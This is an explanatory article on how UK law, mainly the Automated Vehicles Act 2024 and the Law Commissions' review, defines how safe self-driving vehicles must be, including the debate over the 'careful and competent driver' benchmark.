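# How safe must automated vehicles be under UK law?

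## What does "safe enough" mean for a vehicle with no human driver?

An automated vehicle (AV), also called a self-driving vehicle, can drive itself for at least part of a journey without a person controlling or monitoring it. Cruise control and lane-keeping aids only help a driver, who must still watch the road and is still legally responsible for what the car does. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the conditions under which a vehicle may drive itself. The Secretary of State for Transport must first conclude that it can travel "safely and legally" without a person monitoring it. The scheme covers England, Wales and Scotland, and Northern Ireland will need its own rules.

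No vehicle on a public road is free of risk. Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology, told the official review that the safest vehicle is one that never leaves the garage. "Safe" therefore has to mean that the remaining risk is low enough to accept, and somebody has to decide how low that is. British law has never had to set a figure for the acceptable risk from human drivers, because it controls their driving in a different way.

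### A law built around drivers

One half of road safety law covers the design of vehicles, including their brakes, lights and steering. Governments agree many of these rules internationally through the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and approval authorities check new models against them. The other half covers how drivers behave, and each country's police and courts enforce it.

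The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022) explains that an automated driving system is both equipment fitted to a vehicle and what determines how that vehicle behaves in traffic. Although an engineer can approve the system as equipment, no court can convict it of a driving offence such as running a red light.

Most legal duties connected with driving fall on the driver, so removing the driver would leave nobody responsible for them. The two Commissions proposed new roles to take on these duties. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who must be fit to take over when the vehicle signals but cannot be prosecuted for how it drives itself. The user-in-charge keeps a driver's other duties, such as insuring the car and making sure that children wear seat belts. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is accountable to a regulator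 for how the vehicle drives itself. If nobody is in the driving seat, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

That settles who is responsible, but not what standard the driving has to meet. The timing of the judgement also changes, because a court judges a human's driving after something has gone wrong, when the facts are available, while whoever lets an AV onto the road has to judge journeys that have not yet happened.

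### Two meanings of "as good as a human"

The obvious place to look for a standard is the one that already binds everybody else. Under section 3ZA of the Road Traffic Act 1988, in force since September 2007, a person drives without due care and attention if the driving "falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver". This is the offence usually called careless driving. Section 2A, headed *Meaning of dangerous driving*, uses the same imaginary person and a longer drop. The driving must fall "far below" the standard, and the danger in it must also be one that such a driver would plainly see. (The 2024 Act reverses the adjectives to "careful and competent", with no change of meaning.)

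The standard of comparison can depend on who is driving. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance, prosecutors compare police officers who have the prescribed training and are driving on police business with a careful and competent constable who has the same training.

This standard of conduct applies to how someone drove on one occasion, so the court does not need to know the driver's collision rate per million miles. Magistrates or a jury decide what a careful and competent driver would have done on the same road, in the same weather and with the same hazards, such as a child at the kerb. The outcome does not settle whether the driver met the standard. Overtaking on a blind bend falls below it even if nothing was coming the other way, while a driver who hits a pedestrian may have met it if no careful driver could have stopped in time.

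Analysts calculate the accident rate of the average human driver by dividing the collisions on a road network by the miles or hours that people drove. Mobileye gave the review a figure of this kind, one accident in every 50,000 hours of driving, which it called a "back of the envelope" calculation from American data. Such figures cover everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, drugged, exhausted, looking at a phone or banned from driving. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission point out that careful and competent drivers cause very few accidents, so a benchmark based on them is much stricter than one based on the average driver. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on safety principles, likewise treats careful and competent driving as the higher standard.

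Comparing vehicles with the average human driver and judging their conduct can also give different answers about the same vehicles. A fleet might injure half as many people per mile as human drivers do, but have one car a month drive through a red light at a pedestrian crossing. It would comfortably pass the comparison with the average, yet commit a dozen acts a year for which a human driver could face prosecution. Another fleet might brake in ways that drivers behind do not expect, so that they keep running into it. Its collision record could look worse than the average even though each manoeuvre, taken individually, is hard to fault.

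Each measure also has a practical weakness. An average is unreliable until the vehicles have covered a great many miles. Examiners can judge conduct from a single manoeuvre, but they may honestly disagree about it, and the 1988 Act gives them no checklist of behaviours. Parliament wrote the Act's test to assign blame to individuals, not to certify a fleet of vehicles running the same software.

### The Law Commissions' review

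In 2018 the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a joint unit of the transport and business departments, asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission to review the law on automated vehicles. The Commissions are public bodies that recommend law reform, and this was their first project to reform the law ahead of a technology. Under the terms of reference, they were to find gaps and uncertainties in the law and propose repairs, but not to consider whether Britain should want automated vehicles.

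The review lasted more than three years and included three consultations. The first, in November 2018, covered safety assurance and civil and criminal liability, and drew 178 written responses. The second, in October 2019, covered passenger services with no driver on board and drew 109. The third, in December 2020, set out a complete regulatory scheme and drew 117. The Law Commission's project page, *Automated Vehicles*, lists a total of 404 responses and more than 350 meetings. The joint report, published on 26 January 2022, contains 75 recommendations, the first of which is for a new Act of Parliament.

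Nicholas Paines KC (then QC) was the commissioner responsible in England and Wales. The Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, the press release that accompanied the report, calls him Public Law Commissioner and quotes him alongside David Bartos, who led the work at the Scottish Law Commission. The report's conclusions belong to both Commissions, each with five commissioners when they agreed the text in December 2021, although people sometimes attribute them to Paines personally. The best-known conclusion is that how much risk to accept is a political question for ministers.

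### From approval to the road

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024 and kept the main features of the Commissions' scheme. A vehicle must pass two stages before it may drive itself, and a third stage continues for as long as it is in use.

The first step is type approval, in which an authority tests whether a model meets technical, safety and environmental standards. In the Commissions' design, a manufacturer could seek approval for the driving system under UNECE rules or a domestic scheme, and the whole vehicle would then need British approval either way. The UK government said in June 2026 that a new UNECE regulation on automated driving systems should come into force in early 2027 if member states adopt it. Type approval allows a company to sell the vehicle but does not allow the vehicle to drive itself.

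For that the company needs authorisation, and here the question of safety becomes a legal one. Under section 3 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 the Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle only if, in the minister's opinion, it satisfies the self-driving test in section 1. The test has two limbs. Someone must have designed or adapted the vehicle with the intention that one of its features will let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be capable of doing so "safely and legally". Section 1 then defines the terms:

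- A vehicle travels "autonomously" if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention".
- It travels "legally" if it does so "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".
- It travels "safely" if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard".

The last definition is nearly circular. On the standard definition, which the Law Commissions had cited, a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. Section 1 repeats that idea without applying it. It gives no number, makes no comparison with human drivers, and does not specify whether the acceptance that counts is the passenger's or that of a cyclist in the next lane who never chose to share the road with the vehicle. It does require the minister, when assessing safety, to have "particular regard" to a separate statement of safety principles.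 Under section 2, that statement must aim at a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

Under section 1, the minister also assesses a vehicle for the locations and circumstances in which it is intended to travel, so the same car could pass on a motorway in daylight and fail in a city centre. An authorisation must therefore specify the feature that drives, where and when it may do so, and whether it needs a user-in-charge. The company responsible for the vehicle must be of good repute and good financial standing, and competent to ensure the vehicle continues to meet the test for as long as the authorisation lasts.

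In-use regulation starts once authorised vehicles are on the road. The minister can demand information and interviews from the company, and must assess each year how authorised vehicles are performing. Under section 8, the minister can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's agreement if the company has breached a requirement, the vehicle no longer satisfies the self-driving test, or the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction. Under section 1, a vehicle can be authorised despite some risk that it will break a traffic rule, but a single infraction is enough to allow a sanction. The minister may act in such a case but does not have to, and so must make another judgement, after the event, about what is acceptable.

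### Where things stand in December 2026

No vehicle in Britain has yet been through all this, and for now none can be, because section 2 bars the minister from authorising any vehicle until a statement of safety principles has taken effect. The statement is still a draft. Simon Lightwood, a transport minister, opened the consultation on it in June 2026, and it closed in September. The government intends to lay the final text before Parliament in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*), and both Houses must then approve it.

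Part 5 of the Act, which creates permits for automated passenger services, has been in force since 15 May 2026. Operators can apply to run taxi-like or bus-like services, including ones with nobody at the wheel. Permits are available but authorisations are not, so a permit does not mean a vehicle has been found to pass the self-driving test. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency decides applications on the Secretary of State's behalf. In London it also needs the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, as a senior official at the Department for Transport told the London Assembly (Connick (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*).

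The vehicles with self-driving software now on London's streets operate under older arrangements. Under a government code of practice, companies may test on public roads without a special permit, provided that a suitably licensed person is always "ready, able, and willing to take control". On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in cars that TfL had licensed as private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must therefore sit in the driving seat, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible throughout the trip (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Because a person is watching the road and ready to step in, those cars are not travelling "autonomously" as section 1 defines it, however much of the steering the software does. When the service began, no operator in London had completed the first stage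 of the permit process.

Little changed in the autumn. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that several American and Chinese cities had fully driverless passenger services but Europe still had none, although companies hoped to launch in London before the end of the year. That month the transport writer Christian Wolmar, a long-standing sceptic, put the number of test cars in London at a couple of dozen, all with safety drivers. He had overtaken one that was stuck in a one-way street because it could not determine whether a car being parked was in its way (*London is the big test for driverless cars*, 2026).

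The government last gave the second half of 2027 as the date for the full framework. That leaves little slack, because Parliament must still approve the safety principles and, as of June, the government had not consulted on the details of the authorisation process.

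## Why did the Law Commissions leave the decision to ministers?

In their consultation paper of December 2020, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission hoped that AVs would avoid any collision that a competent and careful driver could have avoided. They accepted that this might not always be achievable, so they proposed a blend of four tests, with politicians deciding the final balance. Their joint report of January 2022 instead recommended a minimum standard and left the Secretary of State for Transport to decide whether to set a stricter one.

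### Three standards and 89 answers

One of the four tests, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", is the usual British rule for dangerous work. An employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble needed is grossly out of proportion to the risk. This test determines how much effort a developer must make, but not how safe the vehicle must be. The Commissions asked about it separately, and invited consultees to choose among the other three, which do set a level of safety. The joint report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission gives the result.

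| Standard | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | 22 | 25% |
| As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident | 5 | 6% |
| Overall, safer than the average human driver | 24 | 27% |
| A variation on these, or another approach | 38 | 43% |

A "fault accident" is one for which a court would hold a human driver liable in negligence. The Commissions thought that a standard of avoiding such accidents was slightly less demanding than competent and careful driving. The standard appealed to engineers because Mobileye had already turned an interpretation of the duty of care into formulas for safe speeds and distances, which a machine can check. But courts expect more of drivers than such formulas capture. In a 1983 case, the court said that a driver should allow for "the allurement of the ice cream van" and for a young child's carelessness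 in running towards it. An AV might keep to every prescribed distance and still fail to slow down when there are excited children on one side of the street and an ice cream van on the other.

The two-answer lead for "safer than average" means very little, because the consultation was a survey of interested parties rather than a poll of the people who would share the road with the vehicles. Manufacturers, developers and fleet operators made up 20% of all respondents, lawyers 16% and private individuals 8%, according to the interim summary by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission.

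The largest group of respondents rejected all three standards offered. Some wanted a stricter one, including Transport for London, which aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries from the city's transport network by 2041. Others objected to measuring a machine against a person at all. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), a full analysis of the responses, records that the British developer Wayve preferred to show that its system was "doing the right thing", whatever an average human would have done. Five AI, another British developer, criticised the proposed combination of standards, asking what the regulator should decide if a vehicle passed one test and failed another.

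### Small gains now or larger gains later

Everyone who responded agreed that AVs should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the margin. The least demanding standard, a "positive risk balance", requires automated driving to cause fewer deaths and injuries overall than human driving, by any margin. A German government ethics commission recommended this principle in 2017, and a group of carmakers and technology companies adopted it in 2019. The group accepted in its white paper that an AV might do slightly worse than people in rare situations, as long as total deaths and injuries were lower.

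The best argument for a small margin is that delay leads to more deaths. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared allowing AVs onto the market when they were 10% safer than the average driver with holding them back until they were 75% or 90% safer. They estimated that early introduction could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Slightly safer vehicles prevent some casualties straight away, and experience on the road helps developers to improve them. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the British industry's trade body, warned that too strict a standard at the start would cause "needless casualties".

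The argument depends heavily on the vehicles continuing to improve. A fleet that stayed 10% better for ever would eventually have prevented less harm in total than one that arrived later and was 90% better. The argument also depends on the public continuing to tolerate the vehicles while they improve, which the other camp doubted would happen.

People's tolerance of a risk depends on its nature as well as its size. They accept risks more readily when the risks are familiar, chosen and beneficial to them than when they are new or imposed. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Commissions' consultation paper compared the reaction to her death with the reaction to the deaths of Tesla owners who were using the company's driver assistance system. Her death seemed to damage public confidence more, and people saw the Tesla owners as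 having accepted the risk more willingly. The public can also find out who has been killed by an AV, but nobody can identify the people whom safer driving has saved.

An AV could be safer than the average driver and still be worse than the typical driver, because a minority of mostly poor drivers pull the average down. In 2019 the UK had 32.7 million licence holders and 153,153 reported casualties, and the great majority of drivers were involved in none of them. Driverless Futures?, a research project that responded to the consultation, cited early evidence that a sizeable share of the public wants AVs to be at least a hundred times safer than conventional cars, which would bring them close to the safety of trains and aircraft.

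More collision data would not settle this dispute, because the RAND calculation estimates how many people will die under each policy, while the objection is about which deaths the public will tolerate, depending on who causes them.

### Collisions that now end in prison

The Commissions added a difficulty that the casualty totals do not show, which is that Britain prosecutes bad drivers who cause deaths rather than simply tolerating those deaths. Between 2009 and 2018, courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving, including 1,357 for causing death by dangerous driving.

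The average driver's record includes the harm done by drunk and disqualified drivers. If AVs need only match or slightly beat that record, some of their permitted collisions could be as bad as the ones those drivers cause. No individual would go to prison for them, and under the scheme in the joint report, the regulator would suspend or withdraw authorisation only if the vehicles fell below the published standard. A low standard would therefore make crashes that society now punishes as aberrations an accepted part of running the system.

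This is a strong objection to using an average alone, but a weaker one to the whole scheme, because the Commissions also wanted the regulator to investigate individual incidents, issue civil penalties for broken road rules and order improvements. The company would therefore still face regulatory consequences for a crash within the permitted total, but the public might not see a fine or a software update as an adequate response to a death.

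### From "safe" to "political"

The Commissions' argument for handing the decision to ministers has four steps:

1. To call a vehicle "safe" is to judge its remaining risk acceptable.
2. The people who bear the risk must find it acceptable. For AVs that means everybody on or near a road, and their judgement depends on fairness, choice and familiarity as well as on the number of casualties.
3. No test can therefore show what the right level is. Somebody has to choose it on the public's behalf, and that should be someone the public can hold to account.
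4. Ministers should set the level as a policy, and regulators should apply it to particular vehicles with the help of experts.

The Law Commissions were arguing against an approach in the government's 2020 consultation on automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car within its motorway lane. The consultation described the minister's decision to list a vehicle as self-driving as "not discretionary". The decision would depend on whether the vehicle's features met a legal definition. Under one option, a system approved under a listed UNECE regulation by an authority in any one of 56 countries would have counted as safe enough for British roads. The Commissions replied that meeting a technical standard does not make a system acceptable to the British public. Road death rates in some American states and EU countries are more than four times Britain's, so a level of risk that would make roads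 safer there could make them more dangerous in Britain.

The joint report quotes the Faculty of Advocates, the professional body for Scotland's advocates, as calling the issue "quintessentially a policy decision rather than a legal or technical decision", to be made by suitably advised politicians who answer for it. People sometimes attribute this wording to the Commissions, whose own heading in 2020 was "A political rather than technical decision". The Faculty nevertheless favoured the competent and careful driver as the "aiming point", according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Faculty calls for "nuanced" new automated vehicles law* (2021).

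A later UK government report, *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), supports the claim that no test can determine how safe is safe enough. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which wrote the report, found "no empirically verifiable answer" to that question. It also expected uncertainty about what society will tolerate to last until the technology is mature and widely used. Ministers must therefore set the level before they can observe the public reaction that is supposed to justify it. To address this, the Centre proposed a standing committee of experts and lay members to advise the regulators. The government accepted the Commissions' reasoning and chose its own standard later that year.

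### What is left for the experts

The argument does not imply that a minister should decide whether a particular car is safe. In 2020 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission proposed something close to that, with the Secretary of State judging each vehicle on a specialist regulator's advice. Of the 82 consultees who answered, 59 agreed, seven disagreed and 16 made other comments, but the Commissions found that many of those who agreed wanted the regulator to hold most of the power. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders thought the minister's decision should be a "mere formality" once a vehicle had passed its tests. Thatcham Research, which assesses vehicle safety for insurers, said the minister should not be able to overrule a regulator's finding that a vehicle was not self-driving.

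Opponents were more worried about ministers' motives. The law firm Pinsent Masons described the Secretary of State as one politically appointed person under conflicting pressures, and suggested a board instead. The British Parking Association and the Institute of Highway Engineers cited smart motorways, some of which have no permanent hard shoulder, as a warning against letting ministers make safety decisions.

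The final report addressed much of this by separating the standard from its application. Ministers would publish the standard before anyone authorised a vehicle, so that they could not adjust it to favour a company or respond to bad press. Officials would then assess the vehicles. The law would still give the Secretary of State the power to authorise vehicles, as the 2024 Act does, but the Commissions expected an agency, initially the Vehicle Certification Agency, to exercise it.

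Experts also limit what a minister can sensibly choose. The Commissions thought a standard worth setting only if somebody could measure vehicles against it, and engineers and statisticians know what can be measured. Before deployment, they can test a vehicle in many scenarios and report which ones it handles badly, but they cannot give a reliable casualty rate, because that could take billions of miles of driving. HORIBA MIRA, a vehicle engineering company, concluded that until AVs are in wide use the standard can only be "a guiding philosophy". Politics and expertise therefore overlap more than the four steps suggest. A minister who asks for "20% fewer deaths" is making a political choice, but nobody can check for years whether vehicles meet that target. If an adviser proposes counting near misses instead, the adviser is helping to decide what "safe" will mean in practice.

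### The limits on ministers

The Commissions limited ministers' discretion. During the review, nobody had argued that the economic or social benefits of AVs would justify more deaths or injuries, so the joint report made a positive risk balance the minimum. The comparison had to be with drivers in Britain, because AVs could be safer than drivers in a country with more dangerous roads but still less safe than drivers in Britain.

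The standard should also protect particular groups from greater risk than they face now, even if total harm falls. In a hypothetical case where AVs prevented 100 injuries to people in cars but caused 40 more to cyclists, total injuries would fall by 60 even though cyclists were less safe. Early air bags, for example, were designed around adult men and saved many lives but put smaller passengers at risk. American regulators attributed 291 deaths to air bags between 1990 and mid-2008. In London in 2019, 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured, compared with 575 car occupants, so a standard based mainly on passenger safety would miss most of the harm. The Equality Act 2010 already requires public bodies to have due regard to eliminating discrimination, and the Commissions suggested including measures of the risk to disabled road users.

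Above the minimum, ministers could demand a percentage improvement, perhaps one that rises every five years. Consultees' suggestions ran from 5% to 75%, according to the joint report. The lower figure came from Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose answer the report shortens. In the analysis of responses, he asks for 5 to 10% "over (a)", where (a) was the competent and careful driver. Read literally, that is far stricter than 5% better than average.

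### How the comparator moves the target

Ministers could instead compare AVs with a different group of human drivers. One option in the joint report was to count only people who may legally drive, leaving out the harm caused by drivers who were drunk, drugged, unlicensed or disqualified.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that human drivers cause 1,000 casualties over a certain distance. A rule that AVs must be 5% safer than average allows them 950 over the same distance. Of the 1,000 casualties, drunk drivers cause 90, drugged drivers 40, unlicensed drivers 30 and disqualified drivers 20, with each casualty counted once. Excluding those 180 leaves 820. If the excluded drivers cover 3% of the distance, the remaining drivers cause 820 casualties over the other 97%, which is equivalent to about 845 over the full distance (820 ÷ 0.97).

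| Benchmark (invented figures) | Casualties allowed | Reduction from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% safer than the average driver | 950 | 5% |
| As safe as drivers who may legally drive | 845 | 15.5% |
| 5% safer than drivers who may legally drive | 803 | about 20% |
| 75% safer than the average driver | 250 | 75% |

A fleet that caused 900 casualties would pass the first test and fail the other three. A claim of "5% safer" means little unless it specifies the comparison group. Even the stricter pool includes people who were speeding, exhausted or looking at a phone, so not all of its drivers are careful and competent.

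The type of road matters just as much. Motorways are safer per mile than other roads. If an AV fleet drove only on motorways and caused 900 casualties, where human drivers would have caused 400 over the same distance, it would be more than twice as dangerous as the drivers it replaced. It would still beat the all-roads average. Consultees similarly wanted automated buses to be compared with other buses. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research wanted the comparison to be with human drivers in cars that have the most advanced driver assistance, since buyers might otherwise choose those cars.

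### What "have regard to" requires

The Commissions recommended that the new Act require the Secretary of State to publish a safety standard for measuring automated driving, including a comparison with the harm that human drivers cause in Great Britain (Recommendation 6). They also recommended that the authority that authorises vehicles, and the regulator that monitors them in use, should "have regard to" that standard (Recommendation 7).

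The standard would be statutory guidance, which does not bind in the way an Act does. A regulator could depart from it, but the courts have held that a public body acts unlawfully if it departs from such guidance without cogent and compelling reasons. Suppose the standard called for a 10% improvement and officials wanted to authorise a vehicle they expected to achieve 8%. They would have to explain why, and someone affected by the decision could ask a court to review it. The judge would decide whether the reasons were good enough, without having to decide how safe an automated vehicle ought to be.

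## Is a careful and competent human driver the right comparison?

The Law Commissions had left the choice of safety standard to ministers, who made it less than seven months later. On 19 August 2022 the government opened a consultation on a "safety ambition", its name for the proposed standard. The Department for Transport argued in *Self-driving vehicles* (2022) that the law already expects people to drive competently and carefully, so AVs should "achieve an equivalent level of safety to a competent and careful human driver". It added that this was safer than the average driver. The standard was the first of the three options the Commissions had put to consultees in 2020.

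The meaning of "as good as a human" changed over the course of the proposal. It began as a "standard of behaviour", which a court can judge from a single manoeuvre, and ended as a "level of safety", which sounds like a rate of collisions. Several later objections depend on this change.

### The 2022 consultation

The eight-week consultation drew 74 responses. Officials discarded five that were blank or duplicates, leaving 69 from 38 organisations and 31 individuals. The question was open-ended, so officials judged from the comments whether each respondent supported the ambition, and were able to do so for 66. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024), the government's response, reports that 56% were positive, 39% negative and 5% neutral. Among organisations, 73% were positive, which implies that about a third of the individuals were in favour.

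None of the opponents called the ambition too strict. Some had read it as less demanding than the government intended, and others wanted a stricter one.

The government kept the ambition in May 2024. It argued that a stricter standard could hold the technology back and lose the safety gains that early AVs might bring, while a looser one would be unacceptable to the public and might put people off the vehicles. It also wanted the company to answer for driving that fell below the ambition even in situations officials had not tested, since they cannot test a vehicle in every situation it will meet. Ministers could revise the level as the technology improved.

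The evidence for those safety gains was weak. The department cited a claim by the Institution of Engineering and Technology that AVs will make one error for every 10,000 that human drivers make. The department said that a British statistic supported this claim, because it showed that human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in 2020. But that statistic contains no information about how often AVs will make errors.

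The House of Commons Transport Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, had criticised this kind of reasoning in September 2023, complaining of optimistic predictions that rest on "assertions about human error that ignore other risks". An MP later read that passage into the official record, *PARLIAMENTARY DEBATE*. The committee thought the ambition itself "too weak and too vague" and wanted "a clearer, more stretching threshold", according to Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [ Lords ] (First sitting) Debate* (2024), which reproduces the same Commons sitting.

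### How the phrase reached the Act

In the Bill that ministers introduced in the House of Lords in November 2023, the clause on safety principles did not include the ambition that AVs be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The clause, clause 2, required only that the principles aim to make roads safer with AVs than without them. A fleet slightly safer than the average driver could have met that aim.

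Opposition peers tried to write the stricter comparison into the bill. An early list of amendments, the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL]*, contains a proposal from Lord Liddle, a Labour peer, to replace "acceptably safe standard" in clause 1 with equivalence to a careful and competent human driver, and "not just the average human driver". For the committee stage in January 2024, his colleague Lord Tunnicliffe went further, proposing that roads must be safer than if careful and competent people were driving the same vehicles. UK Parliament's list for that stage also includes an amendment from Lord Hampton, Lord Liddle and Baroness Randerson requiring road safety to become "significantly better for all road users".

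The government then put down its own amendment for the report stage on 6 February, in the name of the minister Lord Davies of Gower. Its wording is now section 2(2) of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Ministers must frame the principles "with a view to securing" two aims:

- the safety of authorised AVs will be "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers"; and
- with authorised AVs in use, "road safety in Great Britain will be better" than it would otherwise be.

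AVs could meet one aim without meeting the other. If they drove as well as careful people but were so convenient that traffic doubled, they could meet the first aim while total casualties rose. If they mainly replaced drunk or exhausted drivers, they could make the roads safer overall while driving worse than a careful person.

Before finalising the statement, the minister must consult organisations that represent AV businesses, road users and road safety interests. Both Houses must then vote to approve it. The original Bill would only have let Parliament block the statement, but the government conceded a vote after Lord Tunnicliffe pressed for one. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. A minister could therefore raise the standard from "equivalent" to "higher" without a vote to approve the change, but would need a new Act to aim below "equivalent".

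### Nobody has defined it

A large share of respondents in 2022 wanted to know what a competent and careful driver is and how the idea applies to a machine. Some suggested looking at court decisions on careless and dangerous driving. Those decisions show what kind of driving falls below the standard, but they are much less useful for identifying driving that meets it.

Lord Berkeley, another Labour peer, proposed in UK Parliament's list of amendments for the report stage that a vehicle drives "safely and legally" if a person driving the same way would pass the practical driving test with no faults recorded. Ministers could have replaced this test with a measure of risk per mile once they had the data. The Act contains neither the test nor the risk measure. The test would have been clear, but one faultless drive is little evidence of how a vehicle copes with hazards it meets once in a hundred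 thousand miles.

The government asked again in a call for evidence between June and September 2025. It received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations, including 11 road safety and road user groups, nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers. The government's summary does not name the organisations. A few respondents thought the phrase impossible to define, but most of the 63 who described careful and competent driving gave similar examples: controlling the car smoothly, anticipating hazards, obeying the rules, communicating with other road users and adjusting to the weather.

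The principles in the draft statement of June 2026 are based on behaviours like these, which changes what the standard means. In 2024 the department described the ambition as "outcome-based". In its consultation paper on the draft, the UK government instead argues that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, AVs as a group will be as safe as such drivers. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it for a British fleet. A vehicle could also display every listed behaviour in its tests and still have a rare fault that causes serious crashes.

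### Too low for a machine

The most common complaint in both exercises was that the standard is too low. Respondents in 2025 said that "careful and competent" is not a high bar even for people, and that adopting it implies accepting today's level of casualties. In 2022, 1,711 people died on Britain's roads and about 28,000 were seriously injured. Respondents also pointed out that machines do not get tired or distracted, and that the public forgives a person's mistake more easily than a machine's. One suggestion was to require AVs to be ten times safer than human drivers.

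Freedom from tiredness and distraction gives an AV an advantage over the average driver, but not over a careful and competent one, who does not drive exhausted or look at a phone. The remaining difference is in physical ability. According to respondents, courts treat 1.6 seconds as a reasonable time for a driver to perceive a hazard and respond. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 21 metres in that time. If an AV could respond in half a second (an invented figure), it would cover about 7 metres, and might stop for a child whom no careful human could have avoided. Read literally, equivalence would excuse the AV for hitting that child, even if a software fault had slowed its response to human speed.

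Human drivers have some advantages over AVs. Respondents mentioned cameras that see poorly in bad weather, and systems that misinterpret a scene without detecting the error. People are better at picking up contextual clues and handling unfamiliar situations. An AV's driving may also vary less than a person's, so if it handles one kind of junction badly, it may do so every time.

The government replies that the standard is a minimum, that it is already above that of the average driver, and that waiting for something better has drawbacks. Its consultation paper cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The government used this to show that AVs can be safer than the average driver. The result could equally support the critics, because it suggests that a tougher standard may be achievable,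 at least for Waymo on those American roads.

### Too high, or impossible to measure

Some respondents in 2022 doubted that the technology could match a competent and careful driver. By 2025 the industry complained mostly about measurement. Several companies called comparison with human drivers unhelpful and unnecessary. They preferred to rely on the safety case, which is the structured argument and evidence that a manufacturer must submit under the new UN rules.

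Collision records make this comparison difficult because they cover whoever crashed and do not sort the rest of the driving population into careful and careless. One respondent questioned whether anybody could identify careful and competent drivers to compare against. The department had conceded in 2024 that benchmarking against people was a recognised difficulty, and it has turned towards assessing behaviour partly to avoid that problem.

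Dropping the human comparison would not remove the vagueness, though. A safety case has to show that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", but other respondents thought that phrase was too vague to apply. Somebody would still have to decide which risks are reasonable, and a good driver's performance is one of the few guides that most people understand.

### A threshold from criminal law

A small number of respondents in 2022 objected to the careful and competent driver standard on legal grounds. It comes from the law on driving offences, and one respondent called it "materially lower" than the civil standard for the safety of consumer products.

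If a car's brakes fail without warning and it hits a cyclist, the driver may have committed no offence, because a careful driver could not have prevented the collision. Under product liability law, however, the manufacturer's car must be as safe as people are entitled to expect. If the maker of an automated vehicle had to meet only the driver's standard, it might seem to escape this stricter one.

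The department replied that AVs must meet both. The ambition sets a minimum for driving performance, and product safety law continues to apply through type approval and authorisation. This answer works well for brakes and steering, but less well for driving software, because both standards then apply to the driving itself. If an AV pulls into a gap in traffic that a careful driver might also have chosen, and someone is hurt, it is unclear whether a buyer or a bystander was entitled to expect better. The department's reply does not settle this, but nothing in it stops a court from holding the manufacturer to the higher expectation.

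### Safer for whom?

The Law Commissions warned that a lower total of casualties could hide greater risk to some groups. The law firm Browne Jacobson noted, in its account of the Lords report stage, that pedestrians and cyclists already bear a disproportionate share of the risk on the roads. Lord Berkeley wanted the Act to rule out a net benefit that left some groups worse off. The government responded in May 2024 that "road safety" already covers all road users. This does not fully answer the objection, because a test that covers all road users could still allow one group to become less safe.

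The government had also promised a principle on equality and fairness, and it asked for views on this in the 2025 call for evidence. Of the 59 people and organisations who answered, 85% agreed with including one and 10% disagreed. Supporters worried that AVs might fail to recognise wheelchair users, people with guide dogs, or children, who are harder for sensors to detect because they are shorter. They also cited facial recognition systems that perform poorly on non-white faces. Opponents said that the UN rules already dealt with fairness, or that it had nothing to do with road safety. However, none of the 65 organisations that responded to the call for evidence was classed as a disability group.

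The draft statement now says that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to a group of road users. This is weaker than supporters of the idea might have hoped for, because it allows an increase that somebody judges proportionate. The accompanying consultation paper is firmer, and says that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group.

### What the public made of the phrase

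The standard is supposed to reflect the risk that the public will accept, so the Department for Transport commissioned research on what people think of it. Researchers held six deliberative workshops in three places in the UK, in which participants discussed the issue before giving their views. This method is better for learning how people reason than for estimating what share of the country agrees.

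Workshop participants gave "careful and competent" moderate support. They liked it more once they understood that it was a higher standard than that of an average driver, but many found the words ambiguous without an explanation. They described good driving in terms of behaviour and seldom mentioned statistics or outcomes, which supports the draft's approach. One person proposed the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. Drivers take that exam to show that they exceed the ordinary licence standard, so at least some participants seem to have had a higher standard in mind than the one the law sets.

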